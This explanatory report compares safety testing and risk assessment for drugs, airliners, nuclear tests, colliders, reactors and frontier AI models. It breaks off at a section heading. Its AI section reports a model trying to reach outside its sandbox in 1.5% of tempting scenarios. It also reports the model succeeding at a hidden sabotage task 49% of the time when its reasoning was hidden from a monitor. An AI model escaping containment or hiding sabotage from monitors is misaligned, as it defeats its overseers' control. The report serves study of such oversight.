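# Safety testing and ethical review in the development of powerful technologies

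## What counts as safety testing, risk assessment and ethical review

Safety testing and ethical review are the checks people make on a dangerous or far-reaching technology before they release it and while it is in use. A drug company gives a new medicine to a few dozen volunteers before selling it to millions of patients. An artificial intelligence (AI) company asks specialists to try to make a new model help with a cyberattack. The developer usually runs the first tests itself, and then somebody has to decide whether the results are good enough to go on. People in medicine, aviation, spaceflight, nuclear engineering and genetics have been making such decisions for decades, while AI developers have been making them for only a few years.

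### Four checks and the questions they answer

Risk assessment means identifying what could go wrong and estimating how likely it is and how bad it would be. People can do it on paper, before there is anything to test. A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a finished or partly finished system can do something harmful, or tends to. In red-teaming, people or programs attack the system on the developer's behalf to find ways to make it fail before hostile attackers do. In ethical review, a designated body decides whether the work is acceptable to the people it affects, and can reject it even if the system works.

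Suppose a company makes a talking doll that goes online to answer children's questions. Its risk assessment lists loose parts, a hot battery and rude answers, and rates them all as unlikely. A laboratory pulls at the doll's eyes, overcharges the battery and asks two thousand questions, and the doll passes its safety evaluation. Then a red team discovers that a stranger in the street can connect to the doll and speak through it. The risk assessment missed this because nobody working on it had thought about strangers. The company fixes the flaw. An ethics panel then asks about the recordings and learns that the company keeps every word a child says and sells the results to advertisers. No safety evaluation would have caught this, because the doll is working as the company intended.

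*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, reserves "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as checking that the manufacturer deletes the recordings as it promised. It defines an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives others assurance that a company's claims are accurate or that it meets a standard. A product can have excellent evaluations and no verification if the only people who have seen the results work for the company.

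### From first trial to general release

Most dangerous technologies go through design, a first trial, limited use and general release, followed by monitoring for problems. Risk assessment belongs at the design stage, and careful developers repeat it before each later stage. Safety evaluation begins as soon as there is something to test. Red teams need a working version to attack, so their work tends to start shortly before the first outsiders get access. Ethical review has to come before the first trial on people, because they can't consent to an experiment after it has happened.

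New drugs follow this path most strictly. In the United States, a company first tests its compound on animals, then sends the results and its trial plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator. The agency has 30 days to let the trial begin or stop it with a "clinical hold". Such holds are rare, according to *Step 3*, an FDA guide to human trials. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it begins, must also agree. Phase 1 enrolls 20 to 100 people, mainly to find side effects and a tolerable dose. Phase 2 enrolls up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 enrolls 300 to 3,000.

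About 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% of those pass Phase 2, and 25 to 30% of the remainder pass Phase 3, so only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials pass all three. The later phases also test whether a drug works, so a drug that fails is not necessarily dangerous. Some unsafe drugs also pass, because trials can miss rare side effects. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take the drug has only about a one in four chance of seeing it even once. According to UF Biotility, a training programme at the University of Florida, complete information about a drug's safety is impossible at the time of approval. The FDA therefore continues to monitor drugs after they go on sale.

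Regulators get involved even earlier with airliners. *How it Works* (2026), a guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), divides certification into seven phases. In the second, the agency sets the rules that the particular design must meet. The manufacturer then proposes how it will prove compliance with each rule, and the agency judges whether the proposed tests would show compliance. Flights come later, and the manufacturer's early ones do not count towards certification until the FAA grants a "type inspection authorisation". The agency's own pilots then take part, as Airport Technology reported when Boeing's 737 MAX 10 reached that point. The FAA can refuse the authorisation, as it did for the Boeing 777-9. *Bjorn's Corner*, a Leeham News column on aircraft development, explains that regulators often refuse when a manufacturer has not yet shown that a design is mature enough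 to be worth their time.

### Frontier AI models

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can do many kinds of work, such as translating a contract, writing software or explaining a chemistry paper. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best available.

The developer of such a model builds a network with a huge number of adjustable values, and an automatic training process changes them until the network predicts text and other data well. Further training rewards useful answers and completed tasks. The developer does not program each ability separately. The model learns some chemistry, for example, even if nobody specifically trains it to, because predicting chemistry papers well requires it. An aircraft designer can calculate the load a wing should bear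 and use tests to confirm or correct the figure, whereas the developer of a model can guess from earlier models what a new one will do but has to run tests to find out.

Those tests can miss some of a model's abilities. A model that fails a task when a tester asks plainly may succeed with better instructions or extra software tools, so testers try to bring out its full ability, a process called elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the AI industry's own safety body, warns that a test on an early version may reveal little because later rounds of training have not yet happened.

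The usual stages are also less distinct for AI. A drug remains the same molecule throughout Phase 3, whereas AI developers keep adjusting a model and the software around it after release. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They also point out that a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer, so limited use starts when the developer's own staff start using it.

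This report often refers to system cards and safety frameworks. In a system card, a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. A safety framework is a policy, published in advance, that states which safeguards the developer must have in place at each level of dangerous capability. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development, so a framework does not always include a commitment to stop. The frameworks began as voluntary, but California now requires large developers to publish one and, according to the passage of the law that METR reproduces, to comply with it.

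### Who has to say yes

An official outside the company must approve a drug or an airliner. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general rule like this for AI models.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to design a voluntary testing scheme. Under the scheme, developers give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order authorises no mandatory licence or preclearance. It is less clear how voluntary the scheme is in practice, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system. He may be right, but outsiders cannot check which models the scheme covers because its text was not made public. *White House framework for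 testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that the administration had finalised the text in August without releasing it, and it was still unpublished when Conner wrote in October.

Several companies have also signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. In December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). States have set stricter requirements. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules, lists California's law, a New York act that takes effect in January 2027, and annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028. Congress has not passed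 the bills that would require testing before release.

European law goes further. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risk on the scale of the whole EU market, to evaluate them and to document adversarial testing (red-teaming). *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage of the act, calls for this work before the model first goes on the market and lets either the developer or independent outsiders do it. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, also send the EU's AI Office a safety report on the model before release, according to the law firm BCLP. They repeat the risk process before a significant update, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A developer that has met these testing and reporting duties does not need a permit.

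| Step | New drug (US) | Airliner (US) | General-purpose AI model (US and EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | FDA and an IRB | FAA, which must agree in writing before a prototype gets an experimental certificate | Nobody outside the developer |
| Larger trials or limited use | FDA, which can stop a trial, and an IRB | FAA, through the type inspection authorisation | The developer; in the US the government may examine some models first, by agreement |
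| General release | FDA | FAA, with one certificate for the design and another for production | The developer; EU law requires tests beforehand |
| Is the approver independent of the developer? | Yes | Mostly; some of the manufacturer's staff act for the FAA | No |

US law lets the FAA delegate some of its checks to qualified employees of the manufacturer. The agency says it has never allowed companies to certify their own aircraft, and it stays directly involved with novel features. But in 2022 it adopted a policy to protect these employees from interference by their employers, which suggests that the arrangement needed more safeguards.

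A second limit on independence, shared by all three columns, is that developers test their own products. The drug company runs the trials and sends the data to the FDA. The aircraft maker supplies the engineering analysis and carries out its own flight tests. AI developers also test their own products, but unlike the other two, they can release them without anyone else having to be satisfied with the results.

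### Where the evidence comes from

Anyone judging how careful a developer was has to rely on imperfect evidence. Company documents, such as system cards and internal test reports, come from the people who know the most but also have the most to lose. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information about AI models rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Some omissions are legitimate, because a full account of how a model could help build a weapon would itself be dangerous, but readers cannot tell these from omissions meant to hide bad findings.

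Outside testing removes the conflict of interest, but it depends on access. A third-party evaluator, a body outside the developer that tests a system or checks the developer's claims, sees only what the developer lets it see. The developer often has a large say in the timing, the scope and what is made public. Governments can also restrict access. In October 2026 The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, and had now dropped the request. Testing by outsiders before release can lead to fixes, and Brundage and colleagues cite problems that the British institute and its American counterpart found and developers then fixed. A test that finds no problems is weaker evidence, because the model may be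 safe or the testers may have had too little time with it.

Official inquiries can usually obtain documents and testimony that journalists will never see, but they arrive late and their members have interests of their own. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress had the FAA assemble 24 experts to examine Boeing's safety processes. The panel began work in February 2023, nearly six years after the FAA had certified the aircraft, and a year later it made 53 recommendations to Boeing and the FAA. Some of its members came from the FAA and from manufacturers that, like Boeing, held powers delegated by the FAA. They brought expertise that would have been hard to find elsewhere, but they were also judging a system they belonged to.

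Interviews supply details that documents leave out, such as who objected and how the meeting went. But knowing the outcome can distort memory, so someone who felt vaguely uneasy in March may remember a clear warning after an accident in June. Interviewees may also slant their accounts because they resent a former employer or depend on a current one for their salary. A leaked memo is hard to dismiss as public relations because it was not written for the public, but the leaker chose to release that memo and not others.

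A bias in what gets studied underlies all of these, because investigators go where something went wrong. Brundage and colleagues note that independent oversight of technologies such as cars and aircraft often began only after major disasters, and the detailed histories also tend to follow disasters. Suppose that managers overrule an engineer's warning before each of fifty launches, and one launch ends in disaster. An inquiry will study that launch, find the warning and name the decision to overrule it as a cause, perhaps correctly. Nobody examines the other forty-nine, so nobody can say how much overruling the warning raised the danger, or how often launches fail without any warning. The uneventful launches are misleading too, because a reckless team that was lucky has the same accident-free record as a careful one.

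Drug trials partly avoid this problem because every company must file with the FDA before it starts, so the agency can count both the drugs that failed and those that passed. AI has no comparable count. California's law requires large developers to report critical incidents, but those reports again cover only what went wrong.

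## Estimating the chance of disaster before a first trial

A drug company can begin testing with a low dose and 20 volunteers, but when the first trial of a technology might destroy everything, the people responsible have to estimate the danger beforehand. They can calculate whether known physics allows the disaster, look for places where the same conditions have already occurred naturally, or break the disaster into smaller failures, such as a pump that does not start, and count how often those happen.

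### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In July 1942 a group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how nuclear weapons might work. Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski attended, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), a history of early fusion research. Teller wanted to use the heat of a fission bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to start fusion, in which light atoms join and release energy. He asked what the same heat would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse. If the energy released made the surrounding nitrogen fuse too, the reaction might spread around the world.

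*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by the journalist John Horgan, gives Bethe's account of what followed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to become director of the Los Alamos laboratory, "got quite excited" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the calculations and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller later gave the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos. In December 1943 the two men wrote up studies that found a safety factor of at least 60, according to *The Trinity Test*, a draft history by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

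The publicly available version is report LA-602, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, a year after the first nuclear explosion, so nobody can have relied on it when deciding to go ahead, though the earlier work was probably similar.

The three authors compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose, because a reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains more than it loses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately overestimated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that any two nuclei would react if they came close enough to touch, even at speeds too low for most nuclei to overcome their electrical repulsion. Hot air loses energy when fast nuclei pass it to electrons, which give it off as radiation. Most of this radiation escapes because air is so transparent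 to it.

The safety factor is the energy lost divided by the energy gained. The reaction dies out at any value above 1. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" reports that the factor stayed above 1 at every temperature but fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. The paper calls this decline the "only disquieting feature" of its results.

They had two reasons not to worry too much. To keep such a reaction going, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius, and even a perfectly efficient fission bomb would need over a thousand tonnes of nuclear material to do it. Alan Carr's *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) puts the plutonium in the first bomb at about six kilograms. A region that large would also lose energy through Compton scattering, in which radiation crossing the region would collide with hot electrons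 and carry off more of their energy.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" left open a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some less simple way that had not been modelled. It also warned that a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. It called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

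### Compton's three in a million

According to a popular story, the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, accepted a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for *American Weekly* in 1959. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, but it was slightly lower and the project continued (quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*). Horgan gives the number as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

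In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. LA-602 contains no probability, and nobody could derive one from it, because a safety factor of 1.6 means that the fire goes out every time. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and thought it far too large.

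Bethe knew the calculations better than almost anyone, but his explanations of the story do not quite agree. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 1991 he told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations and was still worried when he gave the interview, which Bethe misdated by more than ten years. By 2000 he was blaming Compton for the number. Kent points out that Compton apparently never corrected Buck, although he had good reason to if she had wrongly portrayed him as willing to gamble with humanity. So Compton probably did give her a figure, and it was probably not based on a calculation.

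Even if the figure was invented, it shows what risk he thought he could defend. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent notes that the magazine's readers do not seem to have objected.

### People downwind of the first test

The physicists had been considering the risk of igniting the atmosphere for three years by the time of Trinity, the first nuclear test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. They considered fallout, the radioactive dust that the explosion would drop on ranches and towns, much later. According to OSTI's *Safety and the Trinity Test*, a US government history, the planners at first worried little about residual radioactivity because the site was isolated, and they recognised the danger to local towns only as the test drew near.

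They did run one useful trial on 7 May, when they blew up 108 tons of conventional explosive with tubes of radioactive liquid running through the pile. Smaller experiments had suggested that 10% of the radioactivity would stay in the soil nearby. According to the CDC history, only 2% did, because the bigger explosion created a stronger updraft than simple scaling had predicted.

Forecasts of fallout from the Trinity test conflicted. Two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force people to leave, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified documents. One prediction was that towns 30 miles away would be exposed to 7 roentgens of radiation an hour. But about three weeks before the test, Oppenheimer wrote that in his opinion nobody outside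 the controlled area would be "measurably exposed", as Carr reports.

Six days before the test, Oppenheimer approved a plan to evacuate residents if their total exposure reached 60 to 100 roentgens, when the daily limit was 0.1. At a steady 7 roentgens an hour, a family would reach 60 roentgens in under nine hours, although the rate falls as the fallout decays. The monitors concentrated on radiation from outside the body and ignored dust that people might breathe in or swallow. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had agreed to monitoring and an evacuation plan largely to avoid legal trouble, and he cared most about secrecy. Soldiers stood by with 140 vehicles, and officials had a press release ready that blamed gas shells in an exploded ammunition dump.

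Army agents had tried to map everyone living within 40 miles but missed several ranch families, including the Ratliffs, two grandparents and their grandson who lived near a canyon with high radiation levels. Experts later calculated that one ranch house, probably theirs, had initially received 7 roentgens an hour. The planners had forecast the size of the danger about right, but they did not know the Ratliffs were there. Nobody ordered an evacuation. Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, reported that no house his teams had checked received a dangerous amount of radiation, but he advised that any future site should have no people within 150 miles. Researchers at the National Cancer Institute have since attributed 9.7% of thyroid cancers among New Mexico's 1945 population to the fallout, according to the National Security Archive.

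The Manhattan Project analyzed the risk of igniting the atmosphere better than the risk of fallout. The people who studied ignition exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, whereas the fallout planners set a high threshold for evacuation and left out inhaled dust. The project put more practical effort into fallout, including a rehearsal, monitors and trucks. The difference in analysis probably has a lot to do with how disruptive caution would have been. Theorists could study ignition at their desks without delaying the test or telling anyone. To protect the ranchers properly, Groves would have had to warn them or move them, which risked revealing the secret. Ignition would also have killed the physicists themselves, while most of the people in the path of the fallout did not know about the test and so could not object to it.

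### When the safety argument itself is wrong

Careful people can still get a safety calculation wrong. Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used a standard formula to allow for this. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report normally supplies only P(X|A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. The total chance of disaster also includes the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is.

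Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader allows only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. Even with a flaw, disaster seems unlikely, so the reader gives that one in a thousand as well:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

That is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a more reassuring report would barely change it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a 1. Using that figure instead of one in a billion still gives a total of about one in a million.

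For ordinary risks, a flaw in the argument might just as easily mean that the danger is smaller than reported, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. The formula's other two inputs are weaker. For the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract scientific papers. They cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. For the chance of disaster given a flaw, they admit that people have very little idea, and many bad arguments for safety concern things that are safe anyway. The formula therefore cannot produce a reliable probability from guesses, but it does show that a single tiny number should give little comfort.

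Bethe thought ignition was impossible, which would make P(X|A) zero. The only remaining risk is then that he and his colleagues had overlooked something. A number like Compton's could make sense as a guess at that risk, but nothing suggests that he meant it that way.

Good physicists can overlook things even when the stakes are high. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Its Los Alamos designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. They understood the basic physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. According to Ord and colleagues, lithium-7 supplied most of the energy. Rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed the omission. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

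Bravo exceeded its forecast by a factor of roughly two to four. An error that large in the wrong direction would have exceeded the safety factor of 1.6 in LA-602. The comparison is a little unfair because LA-602 deliberately overstated the danger and no real bomb could get near the temperature in question, but the same laboratory made both calculations, eight years apart.

### Particle colliders and their critics

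In the late 1990s some people feared that the RHIC, a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, might create a "strangelet". This is a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists wrote safety studies that gave theoretical reasons why dangerous strangelets should not exist and also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it.

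One group used the observed rate of exploding stars to put the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life below one in 50 million, which they called "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent multiplied this bound by the six billion people then alive, which gave an expected toll of up to 120 deaths. He argued that no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, so the bound alone could not show that the collider was safe. The other group had described one of their bounds, about one in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they removed that language and declined to say what risk was acceptable.

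Alvaro de Rújula, a leading author of the first study, thought it "absurd" to multiply such a probability by the world's population. He was partly right, because the figures were upper limits, and Kent agrees that the true risk is zero if current theory is correct. But the physicists had offered the limits themselves as reassurance, so it was fair for Kent to ask how reassuring they were.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a different gap in 2005. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if such disasters destroyed most planets, anyone considering the question would be on one that survived. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. By then the collider had been running for five years, justified by the uncorrected argument.

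Steven Giddings and Mangano built a stronger case in 2008, when they examined whether the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, could make a dangerous black hole. They argued that any such black hole should evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would have made equally dangerous ones long ago. If that was wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues admired this case because a disaster would require all three arguments to fail, but they still wanted someone to estimate the chance of that, with help from experts outside physics.

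Outsiders could find these mistakes because the collider studies were public, whereas LA-602 was originally secret. But publication did not guarantee that anyone would act on the corrections. In April 2003, Kent found that Brookhaven's website still sent readers to the unrevised safety study.

### Adding up failures in a reactor

Reactor engineers have an advantage over the bomb and collider physicists because they know how often pumps, valves and generators fail. They cannot measure the rate of meltdowns by experiment, but they can estimate it with a fault tree, which starts with the accident at the top and works down through the failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities when several failures must all happen, and add them when any one failure would be enough. Adding is accurate as long as the probabilities are small.

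A hypothetical reactor loses its outside electricity once every ten years. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in a hundred, and the core melts if neither starts. The chance of a meltdown in any year is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or once in 100,000 years. Adding a third generator appears to reduce the chance to once in 10 million years.

This multiplication works only if the generators fail independently. Suppose that one failure in ten comes from something that disables both at once, such as a flood, contaminated fuel or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both. The chance that both generators fail is then 0.001 from the shared cause plus 0.009 × 0.009 from separate causes, or about 0.0011.

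| | Two generators | Three generators |
|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | One meltdown in 100,000 years | One in 10 million years |
| One failure in ten disables every generator | One in about 9,000 years | One in about 10,000 years |

The third generator now adds almost nothing. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded nearly all the emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. People can also be a shared cause. The operators at Chernobyl, for instance, disabled several protections for the same test. Engineers now include shared causes in their trees and try to make the backups differ, for example by putting one generator on higher ground, but they can include only the causes they have thought of. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large reactor study of this kind in 1975, and three years later its own review group concluded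 that the study had understated the uncertainty in its results.

### Why AI developers publish few such numbers

AI developers have produced few comparable estimates, partly because they lack the information needed to make them. A language model has no parts with long failure records, as pumps and valves do. Its developer cannot list in advance everything it has learned to do, and may alter it a month after release. Many of the feared disasters also involve people who adapt. Unlike a flood, a hacker who meets a safeguard will look for a way around it.

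Shared causes of failure are also a problem for AI. A developer may use one AI model to monitor another for misbehaviour. If both learned from similar data, the same trick may fool both, and multiplying their error rates would greatly underestimate the chance that both fail. Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do, rather than on estimates of how often it will cause a disaster.

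They may also have less respectable reasons, since a company that published a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe would have to explain why it was going ahead. Some people in the industry do give personal odds that AI will end in catastrophe, but these are much more like Compton's number than a fault tree, because nobody else can check how the odds were worked out.

A developer could still measure parts of the problem. It could run 10,000 attempted attacks against a safeguard and count how many succeed, much as a reactor operator counts how often a generator fails to start. The measured failure rate would apply only to attacks like those tested.

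## How AI developers test their own models

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Before the release, its staff had to judge how much the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Letting people try would have been too dangerous, so they gave the model safer tasks and reasoned from the results. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for the model that it treated the model as having reached a danger level called CB-1 but not the next level, CB-2.

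### From a feared harm to a published judgement

The fear that AI might help terrorists is too vague to test until a developer specifies who the attacker is, what that person can already do and which part of the work a model would make easier. The developer then sets a capability threshold for that harm. In the summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says a model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons, and a model would have to substitute for rare experts to reach it. Anthropic set both thresholds itself and can change them. It recorded a change to the threshold for new weapons in its *Risk Report* (2026), a month before Opus 5.5 came out.

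Testers then need a stand-in task, a safe one that calls for similar skills. They might ask a model to find the mistake in an ordinary laboratory procedure or to design a harmless molecule. These tasks never match the real one exactly. One of Anthropic's tests uses RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. The company's small Haiku 5.5 model beat the much more capable Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, but did poorly at using such predictions to design new ones, so ranking the two models by their predictions alone would have put them in the wrong order. For broader skills, Anthropic asks specialists to work through problems with the model and rate its help. Nine biologists and two chemists did this for an earlier model, Opus 4.7, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI developers.

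For elicitation, developers often test a "helpful-only" version of a model, without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. They also give it time to reason and several attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem one time in five will solve it at least once in 12 attempts about 93% of the time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, scored GPT-5.5 on hacking challenges this way, allowing 12 attempts. That is reasonable for hacking, because an intruder usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked. In a laboratory, each wrong answer could waste weeks, so a model that is right one time in 12 is much less useful there.

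Giving a model more time to reason can lower its test scores. The Future of Life Institute notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google DeepMind model, did significantly worse on hacking tests in its slower "Deep Think" mode. A tester who used only that mode would have underestimated the model's hacking ability.

A model's score on a hard test is difficult to interpret without human scores for comparison. OpenAI wrote three questions about each of 52 laboratory procedures and gave them to 12 people with PhDs. An expert at the 80th percentile of this group scored 36.4%. A model that scored 40% would therefore beat most of the group, though 12 people is a small sample for judging experts in general.

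Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added human scores in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* and found that Gemini beat experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest. The experts had answered a harder version of one test, so that comparison is unfair to them. Even so, readers of the original report could see that Gemini had improved but not that it had caught up with experts.

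The format of a test can also hide an improvement from one model to the next. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, the same as an earlier model, o1, when each had to choose a single correct answer from a list. The test's makers later used a harder format, in which the models had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1.

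Someone then has to judge what the scores mean. Anthropic, for example, thinks a model able to replace its research staff would reach 85% on a set of engineering problems that its staff had already solved. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%.

Anthropic explains its CB-2 judgement in words instead. Its experts found that Opus 5.5 produced few genuinely new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on the abstracts of papers. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice. These are good reasons to think the model could not replace an expert, but weaker reasons to think it could not help one work faster, because an expert would catch many of the errors. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the same judgement about Mythos 5.1, understands Anthropic's assessment to cover both replacing experts and helping them work faster. It also noted that the finding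 depended heavily on human-intensive evaluations. Outsiders cannot easily repeat these because they would need similar experts and access to the model.

Anthropic also argued that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, which had not reached CB-2. But Mythos 5.1 had itself made modest gains over Mythos 5. Several modest gains can add up to crossing a threshold even if no single release makes a large jump, so the comparison is safe only if experts examine each new model afresh.

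The "yes" on CB-1 is a precaution. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes that threshold, so it treats its models as though they do.

Developers also rely more on judgement when a test is "saturated", meaning that models score too high for it to measure further improvement. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated and that the company was "going on vibes". His complaint applies less to the engineering test, where a score of 55.8% leaves plenty of room for improvement.

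Finally, the developer publishes a system card. Anthropic also expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering more than the properties of its models.

### Abilities, tendencies and safeguards

The weapons tests measure what a model can do when somebody is trying to get the most out of it. Anthropic ran them without the extra protections it adds to its products. A model may be able to do something dangerous but almost never do it, so developers also test what a model tends to do.

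Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 would try to reach outside its sandbox, the walled-off computer environment in which Claude usually works. Another Claude model invented situations that would tempt Opus 5.5 to do so, and it tried in 1.5% of cases. Anthropic rated all of them as low severity because the model only read things it should not have, went no further when it met a stronger barrier, and reported what it had done. The company also ran an audit across thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims the best scores of any model so far, while conceding that Anthropic's broader testing "still has limits". The sandbox test is limited because one Claude model was examining another, and the two may share blind spots.

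Refusing a harmful request is also a tendency, and it is weak evidence about a model's ability. Anthropic gave its models 61 harmful coding requests, ten times each. Opus 5.5 refused 81% of the time and Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5%. The test left out the product's other safeguards, so customers might not get help in the 19% of cases where Opus 5.5 did not refuse.

Developers have to test those safeguards separately. Many are classifiers, programs that scan conversations and block the dangerous ones. They can fail by missing an attack or by blocking legitimate work. If a classifier screens a million biology questions, of which 100 are harmful, and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it will block about 10,000 harmless questions to stop at most 100 harmful ones.

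In August 2026, Anthropic cut biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Opus 5.5 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. These are broader than the safeguards on the less capable Sonnet 5.5, even though Anthropic places both 5.5 models between CB-1 and CB-2.

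A safeguard can also work well only under certain conditions. Anthropic tested whether Opus 5.5 could carry out a hidden task, such as planting a secret way into a computer system, while an automated monitor watched. The monitor almost always caught the model when it could read the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic hid the reasoning from the monitor, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time on one test. The company says its monitors do read the reasoning in practice, so the first result is the relevant one for now, but that would change if models learned to reason without writing their plans down.

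### A trial with laboratory novices

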